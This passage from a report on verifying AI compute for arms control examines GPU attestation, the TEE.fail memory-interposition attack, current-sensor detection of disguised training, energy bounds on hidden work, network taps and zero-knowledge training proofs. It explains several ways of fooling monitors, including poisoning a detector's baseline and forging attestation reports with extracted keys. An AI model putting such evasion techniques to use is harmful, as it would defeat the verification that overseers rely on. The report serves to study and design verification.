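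*PRA-TLS* (2026) describes how this can work for two protected programs on one processor. One program talks to the verifier and the other produces the evidence. Both derive a secret key from the machine they run on. The first program sends a nonce to the second, which encrypts it and sends it back. If both programs are on the same machine and derive their keys in the same way, the first can decrypt the nonce. If an attacker has relayed the request to a different genuine machine, the keys differ and decryption fails.

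That method connects programs on the processor. Connecting a GPU takes further steps.

### What current systems bind together

A GPU in confidential-computing mode must be paired with a processor that supports confidential virtual machines. *C8s* (2026), a design for running such machines in clusters, calls the processor the "attestation trust anchor". The GPU needs this pairing because the data and the program start out in the virtual machine, and the driver that controls the GPU runs there too. Gu and colleagues conclude that anyone who compromises the virtual machine also effectively undermines the GPU's protection.

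The virtual machine and the GPU first agree on a shared secret. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from it for different kinds and directions of traffic. Large transfers pass encrypted through a shared area of ordinary memory, and counters prevent anyone from replaying old messages. The verifier can therefore send a puzzle to a program in the virtual machine, which passes it to the GPU through the encrypted session.

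*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) adds a step for a network in which customers do not trust the machines' owners. (TDX is Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines.) Software in the virtual machine first obtains signed evidence that all attached GPUs are genuine and in the right mode. It then puts this evidence in a free field of the processor's quote, so the processor's signature also covers the GPU evidence. *C8s* likewise includes the GPU's evidence in one combined report for the whole machine.

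Putting one report inside another is not enough, because the processor signs whatever the virtual machine places in the free field. A program could place a report there that it had received from a GPU in another country. The quote is useful because it also contains measurements of the virtual machine's software. The verifier must establish from these measurements that the program requests the report from the GPU at the other end of its encrypted session and accepts puzzle answers only from that GPU. This condition is an inference from how the signatures work.

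The condition is harder to meet when the puzzle shares the GPU with the declared work. NVIDIA's *580trd1 trusted computing solutions release notes* describe a mode in which each confidential virtual machine gets one GPU. In that mode, the puzzle would have to run in the same virtual machine as the declared work, next to the operator's own software. The verifier would need to be sure that this software could not interfere with the puzzle program, for instance by feeding it answers from outside. Alternatively, the verifier's virtual machine could take over the GPU for the test, but the declared work would have to stop, so the puzzle would not measure how the two compete.

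Large training runs need many GPUs, so the links between them matter as well. Gu and colleagues explain that on Hopper, NVIDIA's mode for giving several GPUs to one virtual machine leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted, because encryption would slow it down. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both NVLink and the connection to the processor, and a remote party checks a quote from the processor together with a report from the GPU. The hardware is still changing, and Linux gained its first support for encrypting the PCIe link itself and authenticating devices on it in February 2026.

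The encryption also has gaps. Gu and colleagues found that the H100 encrypts the contents of commands but leaves much of the accompanying information readable in shared memory. An attacker who controls the host could change some of this information to reorder, repeat or drop commands. How long a transfer takes may also reveal its size. The researchers tried to read about 4.2 million positions in the GPU's control registers from outside, and 1,042 still returned a value in confidential mode, though NVIDIA has not explained what most registers do. They describe this as a partial loss of integrity but do not report forging the result of a computation.

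NVIDIA's tools can also attest a GPU without a confidential virtual machine. This is simpler and is enough to check a list of chips. But the host's software is then outside the protected area, and the report does not connect the GPU's signature to a puzzle answer.

### When the suspect owns the machine

Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* points out that trusted execution environments, including confidential virtual machines, are meant to withstand an attacker who fully controls a system's software. The system's owner can also open the case and gain physical access to the hardware.

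In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University reported that equipment costing under $1,000, attached to a server's memory, could recover secret keys from the latest protected environments on Intel and AMD processors, including keys for signing attestation reports. According to CyberInsider, an attacker with such a key can produce valid Intel reports without running a real protected environment.

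The attack also affects GPUs because their protection relies on the processor. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* quotes the researchers as saying their work "also breaks GPU attestation", and reports that an attacker could run AI workloads without the protections that attestation is supposed to confirm. The article describes keys taken from the processor, not the GPU's fused key, so the GPU's own signature may still be genuine. But an operator who can sign false quotes can put any GPU report in them, so a combined report no longer shows which software was running or that the GPU and the virtual machine belong together.

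Intel's advisory *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the findings apply to its 4th and 5th generation Xeon Scalable processors and to Xeon 6. Intel had already declared physical attacks of this type out of scope after similar results on older machines, and it has kept that position. AMD plans no mitigations because it also considers such attacks out of scope (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025).

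NVIDIA's response is less clear. SecurityWeek mentions advisories from Intel and AMD but none from NVIDIA. Monfared and colleagues cite NVIDIA documents that exclude advanced physical and side-channel attacks in general. Gu and colleagues are more specific. Their attacker may have physical access to the host, read its memory, replace the GPU's firmware or unplug the card, but cannot open the chip's package to probe the connections inside. The GPU scheme thus inherits its assumptions about the host from processor technologies whose makers do not promise to resist an owner with the right equipment.

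A company may still patch a weakness it considers out of scope. In December 2025, AMD released updates for a different weakness that required physical access, which it also considered outside its threat model (AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* calls the updates extra protection). But the October findings concern the way the processor encrypts memory, and *TEE Anchor* (September 2026) explains that correcting this requires hardware changes. An older Intel design for consumer machines resisted such attacks, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. *TEE Anchor* considers it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes and proposes that the organisation responsible for the machines should endorse those machines.

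That is a sensible remedy for cloud computing. The customer fears hackers, other customers and perhaps a dishonest employee, while the cloud company guards the building and would lose business if anyone tampered with its servers. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a research forum, makes the same point about large cloud companies. It estimates that the attack takes 15 minutes and costs $1,000. It concludes that the guarantee is ["entirely dependent"](the forum post) on keeping intruders out of the data centre, and that relying on this is reasonable in most cases.

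In arms control, the party under suspicion controls physical access to the machines. It can let its own technicians in, give them as much time as they need and keep no record of the visit. The figures in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* suggest that this would take little labour. An operator with 20,000 GPUs, eight to a server, has 2,500 servers. If each server needed 15 minutes of separate work, the job would take 625 hours, or about four weeks for four people. An endorsement from the organisation that runs the machines adds no assurance here, because that organisation is the operator under suspicion.

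Revoking keys doesn't help much either. A manufacturer can revoke a key only if it learns that someone has extracted it, and a state that extracts keys from its own servers has a strong reason to hide the extraction. The verifier can at least record which processor key belongs to which server. Without that record, one extracted key might be enough to sign reports for all 2,500 servers.

Attacking the GPU's own key would be much harder. Gu and colleagues expect that opening the package would be difficult and would probably destroy the chip. Each GPU has a different key, so a successful attack would give the operator only one GPU's identity, and might still destroy that GPU. A state with thousands of GPUs could accept losing some in the attempt, but it would gain far less than from a weakness that all of them shared.

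A treaty verifier therefore can't rely on combined reports unless measures such as seals and inspections stop the owner from working on the servers unobserved.

### What a puzzle and a report add to each other

Producing a puzzle answer takes computation, even for someone who holds the signing keys. An operator who could forge reports for 20,000 chips would still need the computing power of 20,000 chips to answer a full-load puzzle for each of them at the same time. Monfared and colleagues present their tests as a complement to attestation, not a substitute.

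The report, in turn, identifies the GPU, which the puzzle does not do. For the two to support each other, the verifier has to combine them in one session. It sends one nonce to a known program in the virtual machine. The program obtains the GPU's report for that nonce, sends the GPU a puzzle built from the same nonce and receives the answer over the encrypted session. It then puts a digest of the answer and the GPU's report into a new quote, and the verifier stops its own clock when the quote arrives. None of the systems described above has been shown to do this with a utilisation puzzle, so the conclusions in the following table are inferred from how the parts work.

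| Evidence | If the processor's keys are secret | If the owner has extracted them |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle answer alone | Some device did the work | Some device did the work |
| GPU report alone | The listed GPU signed a fresh challenge | The listed GPU signed a fresh challenge |
| Both, without a shared session | Both of these, but possibly on different devices | Both of these, but possibly on different devices |
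| Both, in one session with known software | The listed GPU did the work | Both of these, but possibly on different devices |

If the keys are secret, the combination also makes the estimate of the GPU's spare capacity more reliable, because the known program accepts no answers from other devices.

A signature cannot establish the GPU's true maximum rate, and the estimate applies only while the test is running. Even if the keys are secure, a signed report therefore cannot prove that the listed GPU did the work and nothing else, unless the verifier keeps the chip almost fully occupied for the whole period. If the owner has extracted the processor's keys, the report cannot prove that the listed GPU did the work at all.

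## What other evidence can tie the work to particular machines?

Signed reports and puzzle answers both come from hardware the operator owns. A verifier can avoid some of the resulting problems by attaching its own instruments to a machine's power and data cables. The operator still chooses what the chip does, but can't forge the readings without tampering with the instruments.

### Recording a GPU's supply current

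A GPU draws current in a pattern that depends on its work. Kimpson recorded this pattern on an H200, about 200,000 times per second, by placing a Rogowski coil on the card's auxiliary power cable. A Rogowski coil is a sensor that clamps around a cable and measures the current inside. The 23.4 hours of recordings cover the GPU sitting idle, running a small language model (168 million parameters) to answer prompts, training such a model, and doing some work unrelated to AI.

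The method needs no examples of prohibited work. Kimpson divided the recordings into five-second windows and summarised each with 25 numbers that describe the rhythm of the current but not its overall size. An algorithm called an isolation forest learned what these numbers look like for declared work (here, idling, reading prompts and generating answers). It then scored each new window by how much the window differed from that work. Kimpson used separate recordings of declared work to set the alarm threshold at the score that 5% of their windows exceeded.

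Kimpson tried five ways of disguising training. Two mixed it with inference, either by alternating between them or by running both at once. The others disturbed the timing of the training steps or lowered the GPU's power limit. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the training windows for every disguise, but those recordings came from the development phase. More independent evidence comes from a separate test day with 188 bursts of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, that alternated with inference. The monitor raised an alarm when three of five successive windows looked suspicious, and it detected all 188 bursts, typically within three seconds.

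It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 20,000 GPUs would produce about 54,000 false alarms a day. This estimate is very rough, because the GPU was busy for only about half an hour of the 8.8 hours.

An alarm means only that the current did not match the declared work. Open training, disguised training and non-AI work all got similar scores, and the detector flagged a training run that discarded all its results. Kimpson therefore compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to investigate but does not establish a violation.

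Puzzles are weakest at showing that a chip did nothing else, and the current sensor addresses that claim directly. Its coil measures only the cable it surrounds, which ties the readings to that cable. The readings don't identify the card at the end of the cable, so the verifier needs a seal or a signed report for that.

### When the operator corrupts the baseline

The method depends on honest recordings of the declared work, made on the operator's own chip. If the recordings omit a declared activity entirely, the failure is obvious. In one of Kimpson's tests, a monitor trained only on answer generation was in an alarm state for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle.

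An operator can raise the threshold by training a model while the verifier makes the half-hour recording that sets it. Ninety seconds of training fills 18 windows, about 5% of the recording. The rule allows that share above the threshold, so the threshold rises to the level of the training scores. In Kimpson's test, this cut detection of the hardest case, training and inference side by side at full speed, from 100% to zero. Declared work set off no alarms, so the verifier would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

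The effect is similar if the recordings the detector learns from include model training. When model training made up 7% of those recordings, the detector missed every window of a different training run.

A verifier can test the monitor by running known training on the chip, but a test with undisguised training is not enough. After the 90 seconds of corruption, the monitor still flagged over 99.6% of undisguised training but missed the disguised run completely. Kimpson recommends that verifiers witness the recordings and test the monitor with training that closely resembles the declared work. They should also spread the recordings over several days, because a monitor with a short baseline from a single session flagged 29% of honest inference from other days.

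The disguises in these experiments did not adapt to the detector, and the experiments used a single GPU running one small model. A large operator runs many models under changing loads, and the baseline would have to include all of these. Kimpson did not test how much recording such a baseline would take.

### How much work can a power meter exclude?

A verifier could try to estimate how much computation a chip did from the energy it used, instead of looking for the pattern of training. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work a trusted energy reading could not rule out.

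But the energy per operation varies. On an A100, an operation in a 16-bit format common in AI took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on which numbers the chip multiplied. Multiplying zeros takes less energy because fewer transistors switch. An operator can therefore do the declared work with numbers that take little energy, let the verifier assume numbers that take more, and use the difference in energy for hidden work.

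An A100 can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. In the worst case, the declared work uses 42% of that, or 131 trillion, and draws anywhere from about 144 to 287 watts depending on the numbers it processes, a difference of 143 watts. The chip's background consumption can vary by another 41 watts, which brings the total to 184 watts. The hidden operations that need the least energy use 8-bit numbers and take 0.51 picojoules each, so 184 watts can power about 361 trillion of them per second, or 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity. The ratio can exceed 1 because the chip does 8-bit operations twice as fast, so they just fit into the 58% of the time that the declared work leaves free.

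This is an upper limit, and perhaps no program can reach all these extremes at once. To test how much an operator could hide in practice, Kimpson and colleagues ran an honest program and a cheating one that used the same total energy. The cheating program did all the declared work plus hidden operations equal to 41% of the chip's capacity.

More information or stronger assumptions lower the limit. Each row of the table adds a condition to those above it.

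| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work it cannot exclude, as a multiple of the chip's capacity |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy that the declared work needs, from repeating it | 0.34 |
| That hidden work resembles two language-model layers the researchers measured | 0.071 |
| That the chip was never in a cold, idle state | 0.059 |

Repeating the declared work helps only if the verifier knows the chip's clock speed, which no verifier can yet observe independently. Without knowing the clock speed, the limit stays at about 1. The last two rows also depend on assumptions about what the operator is doing. Even if all the conditions held, 5.9% of the capacity of 20,000 chips would equal the capacity of about 1,180 chips.

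The researchers also took their energy readings from the GPU's own counter, which was reasonable in a laboratory. An outside meter would also measure the energy used for cooling and lost in the power supply, which would leave more room for hidden work.

These weak limits are consistent with the strong results from the current sensor. The energy calculation uses only total energy and allows for any program the operator might run. The sensor's detector uses rapid changes in the current, and Kimpson tested it against five particular disguises, so it may miss others.

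### Pooling the chips' own readings

GPUs also report their power draw, clock speed, temperature and memory use. Kimpson cites a detector by Rahman and Tajdari that used such readings to identify training with 98% accuracy across nine types of GPU, although detection fell to 43% against one method of disguising the training.

One proposal is for publicly funded computing clusters to pool these readings, labelled with what each chip was doing. Researchers could then develop detectors on realistic data and agree on standards. Switzerland's Alps cluster, which has more than 10,000 GPUs, could go first. The proposal's author concedes that an operator can manipulate, forge or replay the counters, and that the clusters that volunteer would not be the ones people are worried about. Even with better detectors, readings from a suspect's own chips are evidence about the work or the machine only if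 the verifier has another reason to trust them.

### Recording traffic and recomputing samples

An energy reading cannot confirm that the declared work took place at all. A verifier can check this by repeating some of it. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a way to do so without showing the verifier any models or customer data:

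1. Optical splitters copy the traffic on every cable that leads in or out of a group of servers. A simple device called a network tap hashes the copy and sends the verifier only the hashes. The operator keeps the traffic itself.
2. The operator lists which hashes belong to which piece of work.
3. The verifier later picks random items from the record. The operator has to supply the original data to an isolated set of computers inside its own data centre.
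4. Those computers check the data against the hashes, repeat the calculation and test whether the work was permitted. They release only a brief verdict.

The hashes fix the record before the operator knows which items the verifier will choose. Since neither side trusts the other's processors, the operator, the verifier and a third party each provide a computer, and a verdict leaves the room only if all three agree.

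Rounding errors could make a rerun give a different result even if the operator was honest. Cankaya argues that a rerun can match the original exactly if the operator records which GPU model it used, the AI model's parameters, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests it processed together.

The sampling follows the same formula as the partial memory checks. If 1% of the records are false, a verifier who checks 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 0.1% are false, the same chance takes 3,000 checks. The number of checks needed does not grow with the number of records. But even a small percentage of false records can cover a lot of work. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 GPUs answer 17 billion requests a day, so 0.1% is 17 million requests.

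Recomputation gives the verifier far more detail about the work than a current sensor does, including which model ran and what it produced, but it identifies the machine less precisely. A tap ties the work to the servers behind a cable, which in Cankaya's design could hold a few hundred chips, but it doesn't show which chips did the work. The tap's record could also expose an operator who forwards puzzles to another site, because the forwarded message would cross a tapped cable without any declared work to explain it. It would not expose forwarding between servers behind the same cable, because those messages never reach a tap.

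The operator might also train a model inside the group and send it out by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to keep such channels below about a thousand bits per second than to block them completely. At that rate, a model with 70 billion 16-bit parameters would take about 35 years to send, but a page of text would take less than half a minute. The limit therefore does much less to stop secret use of a model that is already inside.

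The verifier has to trust that the taps cover every cable and that nobody has tampered with them. Parts of the system have not been built, including a hard-wired device to remove messages hidden in the timing and headers of network traffic.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Cankaya's alternative is to replace the isolated computers with zero-knowledge proofs if these become practical. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a design for large training runs.

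Before training, the operator publishes hashes that commit it to the training data, the model's design and the initial parameters. At every training step, the GPUs publish hashes of selected intermediate results. The verifier later picks a step, and the operator repeats it from saved parameters. The operator then produces a proof that the results match the published hashes and follow from the declared procedure. The data, the design and the parameters stay secret.

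Checking every multiplication would take too much computation, and Freivalds' algorithm fails because of the same rounding errors that complicate the matrix puzzle. The proof therefore covers 4,605 randomly chosen entries of each large matrix product. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is about 10⁻²⁰. If only one entry in 10,000 is wrong, the chance of missing the errors is about 63%.

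Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times more expensive. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect their design, excluding the proofs, to add 2–10% to the cost of a $100 million run. Most of that increase comes from forcing the GPUs to add numbers in a fixed order. They estimate that a proof for one step of a 405-billion-parameter model would occupy 1,024 GPUs for about seven hours, so the verifier can check only a small sample of steps.

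Nobody has built the system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, and they list 13 open problems. The riskiest problem involves backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust a model's parameters. No one has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a full language model in the arithmetic that GPUs use, and the team accepts that a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol. Honest runs would also fail some checks, because silent hardware errors look the same as deliberate tampering, and the team estimates that a run of this size suffers 100 to 1,000 of them.

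Even a flawless proof would, alone, provide little evidence about the machine, because an operator could publish consistent hashes for computation that never took place on the declared cluster. The design therefore adds taps on the cables between servers, and the proof has to match the traffic they record. The taps do not cover the NVLink connections inside a server.

The proof can also enforce a limit on the total computation in the declared run, because each step adds to a running count. An undeclared run on other machines would publish no hashes, so the count would not include it.

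### Inventories, seals and inspection

A current sensor measures one cable, a tap records one link, and a proof of training covers one declared run. Like signed reports, they cannot reveal GPUs in an unlisted building.

The verifier therefore needs an inventory of where each chip is and which key it holds, so that inspectors can check a random sample of machines against it. If 1% of 2,500 servers contain a substituted card, inspectors who open 300 of them have at least a 95% chance of finding one. This sampling cannot find a server that is missing from the inventory, so an agreement also needs a way to search for undeclared sites. Nuclear safeguards, which face the same problem, combine accounts of declared material with on-site inspections and, since 1997, environmental sampling, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note. Chips, however, leave no comparable residue for inspectors to collect.

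Seals keep the inspectors' findings valid between visits. An intact seal on a server's case is evidence that nobody has swapped a card or attached equipment to the processor's memory, a connection that could let an owner extract the signing keys. Cankaya does not expect seals alone to withstand a highly capable state. The proposal adds continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, the cables, and everyone who enters and what they touch.

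Inspection can also miss sabotage. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the impurities in its silicon, which leaves the circuit layout unchanged and is nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. In Cankaya's design, each side therefore trusts only processors it made itself. The parts both sides must trust are simple optical ones, such as fibre splitters, which inspectors can examine under a microscope.

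### A combined arrangement

These measures could cover some of one another's gaps. No published experiment combines them, so the following arrangement is inferred from how each one works.

Take a server with eight H100s in a declared data centre. Inspectors compare the cards with the inventory, record the keys of the GPUs and the processor, and attach a current sensor to each card's supply. On several days, they witness recordings of the declared work and of the puzzle, and then they seal the case. The verifier puts its own small computer in the same rack and connects it to the server with a two-metre cable. A test then has three steps:

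1. At a random moment, the verifier disconnects the server's other data cables. Its computer sends a fresh nonce and starts the clock.
2. Each GPU solves its own matrix puzzle, and the server returns a digest of the answers with the GPUs' signed reports, in a single session with known software. The verifier's computer stops the clock, and the full answers follow.
3. The verifier checks the answers, the signatures and the time. It also compares the current in each card's cable with the recorded pattern of the puzzle.

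Between tests, the sensors keep comparing the current with the pattern of the declared work.

| Part | Threat it removes | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory and inspection | A listed machine does not exist or contains different hardware | Free access for inspectors |
| Sealed case | Someone swaps a card, adds a connection or extracts keys from the processor | Monitoring of the building and regular checks of the seal |
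| Short cable, with the others disconnected | Another machine solves the puzzle | No hidden connection, including by radio |
| Fresh puzzle | The operator has prepared the answers or forged reports without doing the computation | A sound puzzle and strict checks |
| Signed report | Another genuine GPU takes the place of the listed one | Keys that are still secret |
| Current sensor | The GPU does undeclared work between tests | An honest baseline and disguises that the detector can recognise |

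With the short cable, the verifier no longer has to allow for internet delay, but the matrix puzzle still takes long enough for a distant helper to answer in time. Disconnecting the server's other cables excludes both distant helpers and those in the next rack. But it also interrupts any work the server shares with other servers, so the verifier has to either keep the tests short or isolate and test a whole group of servers together.

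A short cable is more useful for memory tests. According to Cankaya, reading another server's memory over a fast data-centre network takes one to two microseconds, compared with 0.2 microseconds or less for the server's own memory. A probe close to the server could in principle measure that difference, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration.

The current sensor can also check the puzzle without a secret key, so this check would remain useful even if the owner had extracted the processor's keys. If another GPU solves the puzzle, the listed card still has to draw current in the puzzle's pattern at the right moment. The simplest way to do that is to run the puzzle on the listed card, in which case the operator gains nothing from using the other GPU. How closely other work could imitate the pattern is unknown, because Kimpson did not record any utilisation puzzles.

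The verifier's computer could sometimes send a short disguised training job instead of a puzzle, to confirm that the sensor still raises an alarm. That would guard against the silent failures that a corrupted baseline causes.

The arrangement would not reveal that an operator was using a permitted model for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign, because the chip, the program and the pattern of the current could all match what the operator had declared. To detect such misuse, the verifier would have to examine samples of the model's output, as in Cankaya's design.
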